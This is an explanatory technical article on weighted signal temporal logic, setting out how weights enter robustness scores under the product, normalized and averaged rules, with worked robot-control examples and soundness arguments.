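# Weighted Signal Temporal Logic: Encoding Priorities and Preferences Among Requirements

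## Signal temporal logic and why its score ignores priorities

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a voltage, a car's position or the distance between a drone and the nearest wall. A recording of these quantities either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, and also has a numerical score that increases with the margin by which it satisfies the formula. Weighted signal temporal logic (wSTL) extends STL by letting a designer attach positive numbers to parts of a formula, or to points in time, so that the score reflects which of them matter more. Engineers use such languages to check recorded or simulated behaviour and to compute inputs that make a robot or vehicle satisfy a formula.

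Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals, and it was used early on for electronic circuits. Their paper *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives a typical circuit requirement. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020) introduced the weighted version in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, which appeared in the December 2021 issue of a control-engineering journal.

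### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal s assigns to each time t a value s(t) made up of one or more real numbers. Time may be continuous, as in Maler and Ničković's circuits, or run in steps 0, 1, 2, …, as in the examples below. The simplest formula is a predicate, a condition of the form h(s(t)) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the signal's value. For example, "position x is at least 8" is the predicate with h = x − 8.

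Larger formulas combine predicates using "not", "and" and "or", along with three temporal operators: "always", "eventually" and "until". Each temporal operator has an interval [a,b] measured from the moment of evaluation, so operators can be nested. Evaluated at time 0, the formula always<sub>[0,7]</sub> eventually<sub>[0,3]</sub> (S > 0) requires that, for every time from 0 to 7, the signal S is positive at some point within the next 3 time units. This evaluation needs the signal up to time 10.

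| Formula | True at time t when | Score at time t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate | h(s(t)) ≥ 0 | h(s(t)) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the score of φ |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two scores |
| always<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | the lowest score of φ over those times |
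| eventually<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the highest score of φ over those times |
| φ₁ until<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some time t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ₁ is true from t up to t′ | the highest value, over all such t′, of the smaller of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s lowest score from t up to t′ |

Papers differ on the end points of "until". *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) requires φ₁ to hold from t up to but not including t′, and the examples here use that definition. Maler and Ničković do not require φ₁ at t either. Mehdipour and colleagues leave "until" out of their fragment of the language.

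### Scoring a formula by hand

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defined the score in the right-hand column of the table, which is usually called robustness and written ρ. The name goes back to work on a related language, metric temporal logic. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas replaced plain truth and falsity with a range of values. Their robustness degree describes a tube around a signal within which every other signal agrees with the original on whether the formula is true.

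Suppose a robot must reach position 8 or beyond within the first four steps and stay at least 1 metre from every obstacle throughout. In STL, these requirements are eventually<sub>[0,4]</sub>(x ≥ 8) and always<sub>[0,4]</sub>(d ≥ 1), where x is the robot's position and d is its distance to the nearest obstacle, both in metres.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
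| x − 8 | −8 | −5 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| d − 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The first requirement's score is the highest value in its row, 2, and the second's is the lowest value in its row, 0.5. A requirement's margin is its score taken alone. "And" takes the smaller margin, so the whole formula scores 0.5.

If the robot instead finishes at a docking station, so that d = 0 at step 4, the second margin and the total both fall to −1. If the robot only needs to keep its distance on the way there, the correct formula is (d ≥ 1) until<sub>[0,4]</sub> (x ≥ 8). This still scores 0.5 on the docking signal, because the distance requirement no longer applies once the robot has arrived.

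If the score ρ is positive, the signal satisfies the formula, and if ρ is negative, the signal violates it. This property is called soundness, and most later methods for adding weights are designed to preserve it. A score of exactly 0 can occur whether the formula is true or false. For example, a predicate with h = 0 is true and scores 0, while its negation is false and also scores 0. For the same reason, the score does not distinguish "greater than" from "at least". Rodionova and colleagues prove a matching result for a variant of the score that measures tolerance to delays, and give an example in which the same formula scores 0 at two times but is true at one and false at the other.

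Only one of the ten numbers, the distance at step 2, determined the robot's score of 0.5. The score would have been the same if the robot had ended at position 20 instead of 10. Mehdipour and colleagues describe this with two terms from their earlier work. Locality means that the score depends on the signal at a single instant, and masking means that only the most extreme part of the formula affects the score. Both follow from the use of minima and maxima, and both affect what a weight on part of a formula can change.

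### Choosing inputs

The main use of the score in this literature is control. An engineer has a model that gives a system's next state from its current state and input, such as a steering angle or motor torque. Each sequence of inputs produces one signal. The control problem is to choose the inputs so that the resulting signal satisfies the formula and scores well.

The preprint by Mehdipour and colleagues describes two ways of choosing inputs before weights were introduced. The earlier one minimizes a quantity J, such as energy use, over the inputs whose signal satisfies the formula. This gives no protection against disturbances, since the resulting signal may well satisfy the formula with no margin. The later one maximizes ρ − λJ subject to ρ > 0, where λ sets how much score the engineer will give up to reduce J. Because the score is sound, any signal with a positive ρ satisfies the formula.

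When the system, the cost and the predicates are all linear, one can write such a problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, often only 0 or 1. The whole-number variables carry the logic. Rodionova and colleagues use a standard device that ties a variable z, either 0 or 1, to the truth of one predicate at one time:

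h ≤ (M + ε)·z − ε  and  h ≥ m·(1 − z)

Here M and m are the largest and smallest values h can take, and ε is a small positive tolerance. If the robot's position x lies between 0 and 20, then h = x − 8 lies between −8 and 12. Setting z = 0 turns the two constraints into −8 ≤ h ≤ −ε, so the predicate is false. Setting z = 1 turns them into 0 ≤ h ≤ 12, so the predicate is true. "Eventually" over five steps then requires the five z's to add up to at least 1, and "always" requires them to add up to 5.

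The number of such variables grows with the horizon and the size of the formula. Two predicates over five steps already need ten, with 1,024 possible settings. Mehdipour and colleagues say that later work turned to smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which allow ordinary gradient methods, because of this poor scaling.

### Two things the score leaves out

Mehdipour and colleagues motivate weights with the formula eventually<sub>[0,5]</sub>(S > 0) and two signals, (0,1,0,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,0,0,1). The score is the highest value in the interval, regardless of when it occurs, so both signals score 1. A designer may well prefer the first, which meets the requirement four steps sooner.

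Shortening the deadline would not express a preference for early satisfaction. The formula eventually<sub>[0,1]</sub>(S > 0) makes the second signal a violation, just like a signal that never rises. The designer in the example accepts both signals but prefers one, which a true-or-false condition cannot express. Averaging versions of the score that predate wSTL also give the two signals equal scores. The delay-based score that Rodionova and colleagues use counts how many further steps each predicate keeps its present truth value. That count is zero for a one-step spike, so both signals score 0 by their definition.

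Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) had already addressed this problem in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*. Their example is an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Operating after 1 millisecond is better than operating after 9.99, but the STL formula gives both the same score. Their new operator, "averaged eventually", takes the best value so far at each moment of the interval and averages these values. It keeps separate positive and negative scores, because otherwise good and bad stretches could cancel and soundness would fail. If the airbag variable jumps from −1 to 1 when the bag operates, the two airbags' positive scores are 0.9 and 0.001. The operator builds in one preference, that the score should fall steadily with delay, and the designer cannot set a weight for each moment.

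The designer has a ranking in mind. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) defines a ranking as a strict order of signals from best to worst, and an ordering as one that allows ties. Sorting signals by any numerical score gives an ordering. The STL score ties the two spikes, though the designer prefers one of them. A pairwise comparison is a single judgement that one signal is better than another. Four signals have 24 possible rankings but only six pairs, so it is much easier to ask people for comparisons. A set of comparisons may leave some pairs unjudged, or form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no score can reproduce.

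The second gap appears when requirements conflict. If no signal can satisfy the whole formula, as when a car must stay in a lane that is blocked, no choice of inputs meets the condition ρ > 0 and the control problem has no solution. Dropping the condition and maximizing ρ gives the signal whose worst violation is smallest, but the designer might prefer a different violation.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people and within 0.5 metres of a marked line, and cannot do both. Plan A follows the line and passes a person at 0.7 metres, for a score of −0.3. Plan B keeps clear of the person and strays 0.9 metres from the line, for a score of −0.4. Plan A has the higher unweighted score, but few designers would choose it.

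The choice of plan also depends on the units. If the first requirement is written in centimetres, plan A scores −30 while plan B stays at −0.4, so plan B now ranks higher, even though exactly the same signals satisfy the requirement. In this sense, an unweighted formula already contains weights, which the engineer sets unintentionally by choosing units.

### Importance and priority

Researchers had met the conflict problem earlier in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older language about the order of true-or-false events. Mehdipour and colleagues name several lines of work that they build on:

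- **Minimum-violation planning** looks for the plan that breaks a specification least when no plan can meet it. In an early version by Tůmová and colleagues (2013) the method splits the specification into fragments and the user puts them in order of priority.
- **Maximum realizability**, from Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), attaches numerical weights to LTL formulas and seeks the system that fulfils as much as possible by that measure.
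- **Priority functions in parameter mining**, from Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2018), concern formulas with blanks in place of some numbers. A search fills in the blanks, and the priority function directs it to some parameters before others.

*This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, by Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, considers a robot that must stay off the carpets until it reaches a pair of slippers, in a room where every route to the slippers crosses a carpet. The user assigns a cost of 1 to crossing a carpet and 10 to not reaching the slippers, so the robot crosses one carpet. The user also chooses how to combine the costs of several violations. Adding them suits independent tasks, and taking the largest suits tasks where failing at several is no worse than failing at the most important one.

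Mehdipour and colleagues found that preferences were poorly understood for STL, which describes real-valued signals over real time, so they introduced weighted STL (wSTL). A signal satisfies a wSTL formula exactly when it satisfies the same formula without the weights. The weights affect only the score, and there are two kinds, depending on the operator they are attached to.

When "and" joins the parts of a formula, all of them are obligatory, and the weight on each part is its **importance**. When "or" joins them, they are alternatives, only one of which must hold, and the weight on each is its **priority**. "Always" is in effect an "and" over every moment in its interval, so its weights give the importance of each moment. "Eventually" is in effect an "or" over those moments, so its weights give their priorities. A higher weight means more importance or priority.

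The same weights can therefore express different preferences depending on the temporal operator. Mehdipour and colleagues take an interval from 10 to 60 with weights that peak at four moments. With "eventually", the weights express a preference for doing the task at one of those moments. With "always", the task must hold throughout, and holding at those four moments matters most. In the two-spike example, a designer who prefers early satisfaction would give step 1 a higher priority than step 5.

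The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret. In another example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a signal must stay above 1 during one time interval, with weight 4, and below 3 during another, with weight 2. They read this as making the first requirement twice as important. But the rule that combines the weights with the margins determines how much margin, in metres or volts, a controller will give up on one requirement to gain margin on the other.

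## How a weight enters a minimum or a maximum

Two rules keep the minimum and maximum of STL but first multiply each part's score by a factor. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) uses the part's weight as the factor. Mehdipour and colleagues use a factor that depends on both the weight and whether the signal satisfies the part. The two rules often rank signals the same way, but they disagree when a signal meets several requirements at once. In that case, a controller that maximizes the score gives the requirement with the larger weight less margin under Karagulle's rule and more under Mehdipour's.

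### The weighted language and its sign conditions

In wSTL, "and" and "or" can join any number of parts, and part i has a weight wᵢ > 0. "Always" and "eventually" have one weight for each time step in their interval, so always<sub>[0,4]</sub> has five. Predicates and "not" have no weights. A formula written without weights has all its weights equal to 1, so every STL formula is also a wSTL formula. Karagulle and colleagues add "until", with two weights for each time t′ at which φ₂ might hold. One multiplies φ₂'s score at t′, and the other multiplies φ₁'s lowest score up to t′.

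The weighted score r is computed from the predicates upwards, like ρ, and has the same definition as ρ for predicates and "not". For every other operator, an aggregation function replaces the plain minimum or maximum. It takes the weights and the scores of the parts and returns one number.

Mehdipour and colleagues do not build one particular function into the language. They only restrict its sign:

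- For "and" and "always", the result must have the same sign as the smallest of the parts' scores, unless that smallest score is 0.
- For "or" and "eventually", the result must have the same sign as the largest of the parts' scores, unless that largest score is 0.

They call functions that meet these conditions sign-consistent, and their theorem states that the weighted score is sound exactly when its functions are sign-consistent. They only sketch the proof, which is an induction on the structure of the formula. The full argument is short:

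1. For a predicate, r and ρ are the same number.
2. "Not" changes the sign of both, so if they agreed in sign before, they still do.
3. For "and", suppose r and ρ agree in sign on every part. If ρ is positive for the whole formula, it is positive for every part, so r is positive for every part too. The smallest of these weighted scores is then positive, and the sign condition makes the result positive. If ρ is negative for the whole formula, at least one part has a negative ρ and therefore a negative r. The smallest weighted score is negative, and so is the result.
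4. "Or" works the same way with the largest score. "Always" and "eventually" repeat the two arguments with time steps in place of parts.

So r has the same sign as ρ whenever ρ is not 0, and ρ is sound.

This leaves a gap at 0, because the conditions allow any result when the smallest score is 0. For example, suppose an aggregation function returns 1 in that case, and consider the formula "not (x ≥ 0), and y ≥ 0" at x = 0 and y = 1. The first part is false and scores 0, so the whole formula is false, but its weighted score is 1. Karagulle and colleagues close the gap by requiring r and ρ to have equal signs for every signal, formula and time, which makes r equal 0 whenever ρ does. The rule of Mehdipour and colleagues also returns 0 there, so the gap does no harm in practice. The condition in their preprint was too strict. It required the product of the smallest score and the result to be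 strictly positive for every list of scores other than all zeros, which is impossible for the list (0, 1) because the smallest score, and therefore the product, is 0.

It is enough to specify the function for "and", because by De Morgan's law "φ₁ or φ₂" means the same as "not (not φ₁ and not φ₂)". To score an "or", one negates each part's score, applies the function for "and", and negates the result. The largest of several numbers is minus the smallest of their negatives, so if the function for "and" meets its sign condition, the function for "or" meets its own.

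### The product rule

Karagulle and colleagues use the simplest option:

r(φ₁ and φ₂) = min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)  and  r(φ₁ or φ₂) = max(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the weighted scores of the parts. "Always" and "eventually" use the weights of the time steps in the same way. Soundness follows because multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign.

The example has a signal with two channels over four steps and the formula "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)". The four steps have weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2, and the two conditions joined by "and" have weights 1 and 2.

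| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s₁ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unweighted: smaller of the two | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted: smaller of 1·(−s₁) and 2·s₂ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, times the step's weight | −1.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.4 |

The unweighted score is 2, from step 3. The weighted score is 6, from step 2.

Under this rule, a weight works like a deliberate change of unit. A weight on an inner operator is hard to interpret on its own, because if the designer doubles both weights on the "and" above and halves all four on the "eventually", every signal keeps the same score.

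A weight cannot change a score of 0. Karagulle and colleagues encountered this problem with a traffic rule that requires a car to come to a full stop. The condition v = 0 on the car's speed becomes "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0", and the smaller of v and −v is never above 0, so every lawful stop scores 0 whatever the weights. They replaced the condition with an extra channel that equals +∞ when the car is stopped and −∞ otherwise, so that the other requirements determine the score of a lawful stop.

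### The normalized rule

Mehdipour and colleagues first divide each weight by the sum of the weights on the same operator:

p̄ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w<sub>N</sub>)

Their score for "and" is then the minimum over the parts of

((½ − p̄ᵢ)·sign(rᵢ) + ½)·rᵢ

where sign(rᵢ) is 1, 0 or −1. For a satisfied part the bracket equals 1 − p̄ᵢ, and for a violated part it equals p̄ᵢ. De Morgan's law gives the rule for "or". Changing the sign of rᵢ swaps the two cases, so a satisfied part now gets the factor p̄ᵢ and a violated part gets 1 − p̄ᵢ, and the minimum becomes a maximum.

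| Operator | Factor for a satisfied part | Factor for a violated part |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | 1 − p̄ᵢ | p̄ᵢ |
| "or", "eventually" | p̄ᵢ | 1 − p̄ᵢ |

The preprint interprets the factor 1 − p̄ᵢ as the combined importance of all the other parts. When all parts have the same positive score, the part with the largest weight has the smallest factor, and therefore the smallest product. The most important requirement thus sets the overall score, and a controller can raise that score only by improving that requirement. When all parts have the same negative score, the factor is p̄ᵢ, so the part with the largest weight again has the smallest product.

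### One example under both rules

Suppose a robot has to pass between a person and a shelf and must stay at least 1 metre from each. The requirement for the person has weight 4 and the one for the shelf has weight 2, which normalize to 2/3 and 1/3. The weights and margins in the table come from an example by Mehdipour and colleagues, which has different requirements.

| Margin to person | Margin to shelf | Unweighted score | Product rule | Normalized rule |
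|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, from the shelf | 0.083, from the person |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1, from the person | −0.167, from the person |
| −0.5 | positive | −0.5 | −2 | −0.333 |
| positive | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

In the last two rows, both rules give the ranking a designer would want. They score coming 0.5 metres too close to the person as worse than coming 0.75 metres too close to the shelf, while the unweighted score reverses that order.

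The rules differ in the first row. With equal margins, the score under the product rule is the smaller of 4 × 0.25 and 2 × 0.25, so the less important requirement sets the score. This difference changes what a controller does. If the gap is 2.9 metres wide, the robot has 0.9 metres to spare and must divide it between the two sides. Let a be the margin to the person and b the margin to the shelf, with a + b = 0.9. The minimum is largest when its terms are equal, because otherwise the robot could shift sideways and raise the smaller one.

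- Under the unweighted score, a = b, so each side gets 0.45 metres.
- Under the product rule, 4a = 2b, so the person gets 0.3 metres and the shelf gets 0.6.
- Under the normalized rule, a/3 = 2b/3, so the person gets 0.6 metres and the shelf gets 0.3.

Under the product rule, raising the weight on keeping away from the person makes the robot pass closer to the person, as long as it can meet both requirements.

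### When a larger weight means less importance

The reversal affects two of the four possible cases.

| Operator | Does the signal satisfy the formula? | Under the product rule, a larger weight makes a part | Matches the intended meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | yes | less likely to set the score | no |
| "and", "always" | no | more likely to set the score | yes |
| "or", "eventually" | yes | more likely to set the score | yes |
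| "or", "eventually" | no | less likely to set the score | no |

A larger weight moves a score further from 0. This moves a positive score away from the minimum and towards the maximum, and a negative score towards the minimum and away from the maximum. A larger weight therefore makes a part less likely to determine the result in two cases, a minimum of positive scores and a maximum of negative scores. These cases are mirror images under De Morgan's law, so a rule that obeys the law and reverses the weight's effect in one must also reverse it in the other.

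The scoring of a violated "or" matters when a controller starts from a signal that does not yet satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot must reach charging station A, with priority 10, or station B, with priority 1, and currently stops 0.5 metres short of both. The product rule takes the larger of −5 for A and −0.5 for B, so moving towards B is the direct way to raise the total score. The normalized rule takes the larger of −0.045 for A and −0.45 for B, so the robot moves towards A. Mehdipour and colleagues give a similar example with the same weights and present moving towards the preferred alternative as an advantage of their formulation.

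"Until" is a maximum of minima, so both effects occur within one operator when a signal satisfies it. Raising both weights for one arrival time makes that time more likely to set the score, as intended. But raising only the weight on φ₁ makes φ₁ less likely to set the score.

Inverting the weights favours the person only when both requirements are satisfied. With weights of 1/4 for the person and 1/2 for the shelf, the product rule gives the person more of the spare room. But when the robot is 0.25 metres too close to both, the weighted values are −0.0625 for the person and −0.125 for the shelf, so the shelf counts as the worse violation. No fixed factor works in both cases, because the important part must have a smaller factor when the "and" is satisfied and a larger one when it is violated. The factor has to depend on the sign of the value, as in the normalized rule.

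Karagulle and colleagues introduce the weighted logic as a way to represent priorities and preferences. They replace the normalized rule with their own without comparing the two or discussing the reversal. Two years later, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic with Applications*, used the product rule again and wrote that each learned weight "quantifies the relative importance" of its part of the formula. One of their formulas describes a good Formula 1 race as a conjunction of five requirements. Based on weights fitted to past results, they report that starting position was the most important, followed by lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and completed laps. This ranking leaves out cars that failed to start or finish.

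That reading presumably takes the largest weight as the most important. If so, it is right for a car that violates some requirements but backwards for a car that satisfies them all. Many cars probably satisfy them all, because the thresholds are loose (for example, a starting position of 20th or better and pit stops of at most 30 seconds). Even when it is clear whether a larger weight means more or less importance, a reader cannot tell from the weights alone which requirement decides a car's score. A requirement with a large weight can still set the minimum if cars usually meet it by a small margin.

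A learning method can still fit the comparisons, because it can choose whichever numbers reproduce them, but the explanation that a designer or user takes from those numbers is wrong. Under the product rule, the weight can be read in all four cases as the number of points that each metre of margin or violation is worth. A requirement that gains points quickly needs few metres, so the controller uses its spare room for other requirements.

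### Where the normalized rule breaks down

The normalized rule gets the direction right in all four cases, but it has problems of its own.

**Equal weights do not reproduce the unweighted score.** If N parts have equal weights, each p̄ᵢ is 1/N. The unweighted score is then multiplied by (N−1)/N for a satisfied "and" and by 1/N for a violated one. For "or" the two factors swap. Mehdipour and colleagues note that the rule is not idempotent, meaning that if every part scores c, the result need not be c. Their alternative rule, which uses weighted averages instead of minima and maxima, is idempotent.

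For a single operator this only rescales the score. In a nested formula, operators with different numbers of parts get different factors, and the ranking can change. The robot in the earlier five-step example had to reach position 8 and keep its distance from obstacles, with margins of 2 and 0.5 metres. With every weight equal to 1, "eventually" multiplies its 2 by 1/5 and "always" multiplies its 0.5 by 4/5, so both come to 0.4 and the two margins count equally.

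The distortion grows with the horizon. Consider two plans for the same task over 50 steps, again with all weights equal to 1. In the first, the robot reaches the goal but hits an obstacle on the way, so its distance margin is −1. "Always" multiplies this by 1/50, which gives −0.02. In the second, the robot avoids every obstacle but stops 3 centimetres short of the goal. "Eventually" multiplies −0.03 by 49/50, which gives −0.029. The "and" halves both numbers, so the plan with the collision scores higher. The unweighted scores, −1 and −0.03, rank the plans the other way. Leaving all the weights at 1 can therefore express a strong preference that the designer did not intend.

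The trade-off between two satisfied requirements depends on the other requirements in the formula. With two parts, a weight ratio of 2 gives the important one twice the margin, as in the corridor. With ten requirements, one with weight 2 and nine with weight 1, the factors for satisfied parts are 9/11 and 10/11, so the important requirement gets only 11% more margin than each of the others. For violated parts the factors are 2/11 and 1/11, and the ratio is still 2. The weight therefore has a much weaker effect on margins than on violations, and its effect on margins weakens further with each requirement the designer adds. The product rule avoids this problem because the ratio between two weights stays the same whatever else is in the formula.

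**Uneven weights shrink positive scores.** With margins of 0.25 on both sides, weights of 4 and 2 give a score of 0.083, but weights of 100 and 1 give about 0.0025. Mehdipour and colleagues let the engineer require a score above a threshold ε. With ε = 0.01, the signal passes under the first pair of weights and fails under the second, although the robot's behavior is the same.

**A single part can score 0.** If an operator has only one part, p̄₁ = 1 and the factor 1 − p̄₁ is 0. The journal proof of soundness excludes this case by assuming that every p̄ᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the syntax allows it. For example, always<sub>[10,10]</sub> and eventually<sub>[10,10]</sub> can both express that the robot must be at the dock at step 10. If the robot meets the condition by 2 metres, "always" scores 0 and "eventually" scores 2. If it misses by 2 metres, they score −2 and 0. Software can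 avoid this by removing operators that have only one part.

**In continuous time the sign can flip.** The preprint also defines the rule for continuous time, where the normalized weight at time t is the weight divided by its integral over the interval. This is a density, so it can be larger than 1. On an interval of half a second with constant weights, the density is 2, so the factor 1 − p̄ is −1. A signal that satisfies "always" by 0.25 at every moment then scores −0.25. A signal that misses "eventually" by 0.25 at every moment scores +0.25, which is worse because a controller that accepts any positive score would accept this violation. If time is measured in milliseconds instead, the interval is 500 units long, the density is 0.002, and the signs are correct. The journal version defines the rule in discrete time and proves soundness there. In a remark, it extends the definitions to continuous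 time by replacing sums with integrals, which brings the problem back.

The sign conditions also allow a simpler rule that is in neither paper. For "and", it divides a satisfied part's score by its weight, multiplies a violated part's score by its weight, and takes the minimum. De Morgan's law again gives the version for "or". The factors are always positive, so the score is sound, including for a single part. Setting all weights to 1 gives back the unweighted score. In the corridor, the person gets 0.6 metres and the shelf 0.3, and adding further requirements does not change that ratio. The rule does not divide by a sum, so short intervals in continuous time cause no sign errors either. It shares one drawback with the product rule. A designer can shift weight between inner and outer operators without changing any score, so an inner weight means little by itself.

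### The requirements of Fagin and Wimmers

Database researchers had asked how weights should enter a score well before wSTL. Fagin and Wimmers (1996), in *Incorporating user preferences in multimedia queries*, considered searches whose conditions hold to a degree between 0 and 1, such as "red" and "round". A scoring rule, often the minimum, combines the degrees into one number, and the user may care more about colour than about shape. Fagin and Wimmers give a formula that adds weights to any such scoring rule and satisfies these requirements:

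- If all weights are equal, the result is the unweighted score.
- A part with weight 0 drops out without affecting the result.
- The result changes continuously with the weights.
- The result is locally linear. If two sets of weights put the parts in the same order of importance, then weights halfway between them give a score halfway between the two scores.

Their weights θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ … add up to 1. For two parts and the minimum, the formula is

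(θ₁ − θ₂)·x₁ + 2θ₂·min(x₁, x₂)

where x₁ is the score of the more important part. With θ₁ = θ₂ = ½ this is just the minimum, and with θ₂ = 0 it is x₁.

| Requirement | Product rule | Normalized rule | Fagin and Wimmers's formula with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights give the unweighted score | only if the weights are all 1 | no | yes |
| A part with weight 0 drops out | no | no | yes |
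| Locally linear | no | no | yes |
| Sound | yes | in discrete time, with at least two parts per operator | no |

Weights in wSTL must be positive, so the second row concerns weights close to 0. Under the product rule, a satisfied part with a tiny weight has a tiny score, which becomes the minimum, so the least important requirement determines how satisfying signals rank. Under the normalized rule with weights 1, 1 and nearly 0, the factors for satisfied parts are about ½, ½ and 1. The third part still sets the score whenever its margin is less than half of each of the other margins.

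Local linearity fails because the minimum switches from one part to another as the weights change. With margins of 1 and 2 under the product rule, weights of (0.9, 0.1) give a score of 0.2 and weights of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5. The midpoint, (0.7, 0.3), gives 0.6, which is higher than both, while local linearity requires 0.35. The normalized rule produces the same three scores when the margins are 2 and 1. A designer who adjusts a weight gradually under either rule may see the score rise and then fall.

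Fagin and Wimmers's formula has none of these irregularities, but it is not sound for scores that can be negative. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, it becomes x₁/3 + 2·min(x₁, x₂)/3. If the robot clears the person by 3 metres and misses the required distance from the shelf by 1 metre, the formula gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, a positive score even though the robot violates a requirement. This problem could not arise in the database setting, where degrees are never negative and no boundary separates satisfied from violated.

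More unequal weights make the problem worse. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula is 0.6x₁ + 0.4·min(x₁, x₂), and margins of 0.9 and 0 score 0.54. If every metre gained on one side is lost on the other, moving another metre towards the shelf changes the margins to 1.9 and −1 and raises the score to 0.74. Each further metre adds another 0.2, so a controller that maximizes this score would violate the less important requirement more and more until something else stopped it.

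No scoring rule can get around this, because a sound rule cannot both change continuously with the weights and drop parts with weight 0. Suppose one part of an "and" has weight 1 and scores 3, and the other has weight w and scores −1. A sound rule gives a negative score for every w above 0, however small. If the score changes continuously with w, it cannot be positive at w = 0. But if a part with weight 0 drops out, the score at w = 0 is that of the first part alone, which is positive. So a sound rule must either jump at w = 0 or keep counting a part with weight 0. wSTL avoids this case by allowing only positive weights. A designer can make a requirement matter as little as they like, but must change the wSTL formula to make it optional.

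## Weighted averages, network versions and weights on time points

The product rule and the normalized rule both end in a minimum or a maximum, so one part of the formula at one moment determines the score, whatever the weights are. Mehdipour and colleagues also proposed the averaged rule in the same paper, which lets every part contribute. Researchers who train neural networks on labelled signals also prefer averages, because a minimum passes information back to only one of its inputs and the network learns little from the others. Several of these network versions are not sound.

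### The averaged rule

The averaged rule adapts an older unweighted score. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replaced the minima and maxima of STL with averages, to reward signals that meet a requirement at more time steps and by larger margins. They scale the signals so that every score lies between −1 and 1. An "and" of m parts with scores r₁, …, r<sub>m</sub> then has one of two scores:

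- If every part has a positive score, the result is ((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r<sub>m</sub>))<sup>1/m</sup> − 1.
- Otherwise, the result is the average of the m scores, counting each positive score as 0.

The weighted version uses the normalized weights p̄ᵢ, which add up to 1:

- If every part has a positive score, r = r₁<sup>p̄₁</sup> · r₂<sup>p̄₂</sup> · … , a weighted geometric mean.
- Otherwise, r = p̄₁·min(r₁, 0) + p̄₂·min(r₂, 0) + … , a weighted arithmetic mean of the violations.

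"Always" works the same way, with time steps in place of parts. De Morgan's law gives the other two operators, "or" and "eventually". A satisfied "or" scores the weighted arithmetic mean of its parts' scores, with negative scores counted as 0. If all the parts have negative scores, the "or" scores minus the weighted geometric mean of the violations.

The rule is sound because a product of positive numbers is positive, a sum with at least one negative term and no positive ones is negative, and a lowest score of 0 gives 0.

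Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate the weights with an "and" in which one part always scores 1 and the other has a normalized weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If the other part scores 0.25, the totals are 0.87, 0.5 and 0.29, respectively. If it scores −0.25, the totals are −0.025, −0.125 and −0.225. In both cases, the total gets closer to the other part's score as that part's weight increases.

### What a weight means under this rule

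For a satisfied "and", taking logarithms gives

ln r = p̄₁ ln r₁ + p̄₂ ln r₂ + …

so raising one part's margin by 1% raises the score by about p̄ᵢ percent. In the corridor example, the person and the shelf have normalized weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A 1% larger margin to the person adds about 0.67% to the score, and a 1% larger margin to the shelf adds about 0.33%. "More important" then means "more influential", in a sense that a designer can state in advance.

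When requirements compete for a fixed amount of room, the controller gets the highest score by making each margin proportional to its weight, so the robot leaves 0.6 of the spare 0.9 metres for the person and 0.3 for the shelf. The normalized rule gives the same division here, but only the averaged rule keeps the two-to-one ratio when the designer adds more requirements.

Units also matter less. Writing the distance to the person in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the score of every satisfying signal by the same number, 100<sup>2/3</sup>, so their ranking stays the same. But when a signal violates the "and", each metre of violation lowers the score by p̄ᵢ, so changing units changes how much each requirement counts relative to the others, as it does in plain STL.

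Averaging can understate a large, brief violation in a long formula. Suppose "always" covers 50 steps with equal weights and the signal violates it by 1 metre at a single step. The score is −0.02, the same as for a signal that violates it by 2 centimetres at every step. If the requirement is to keep clear of people, few designers would consider these violations equally bad.

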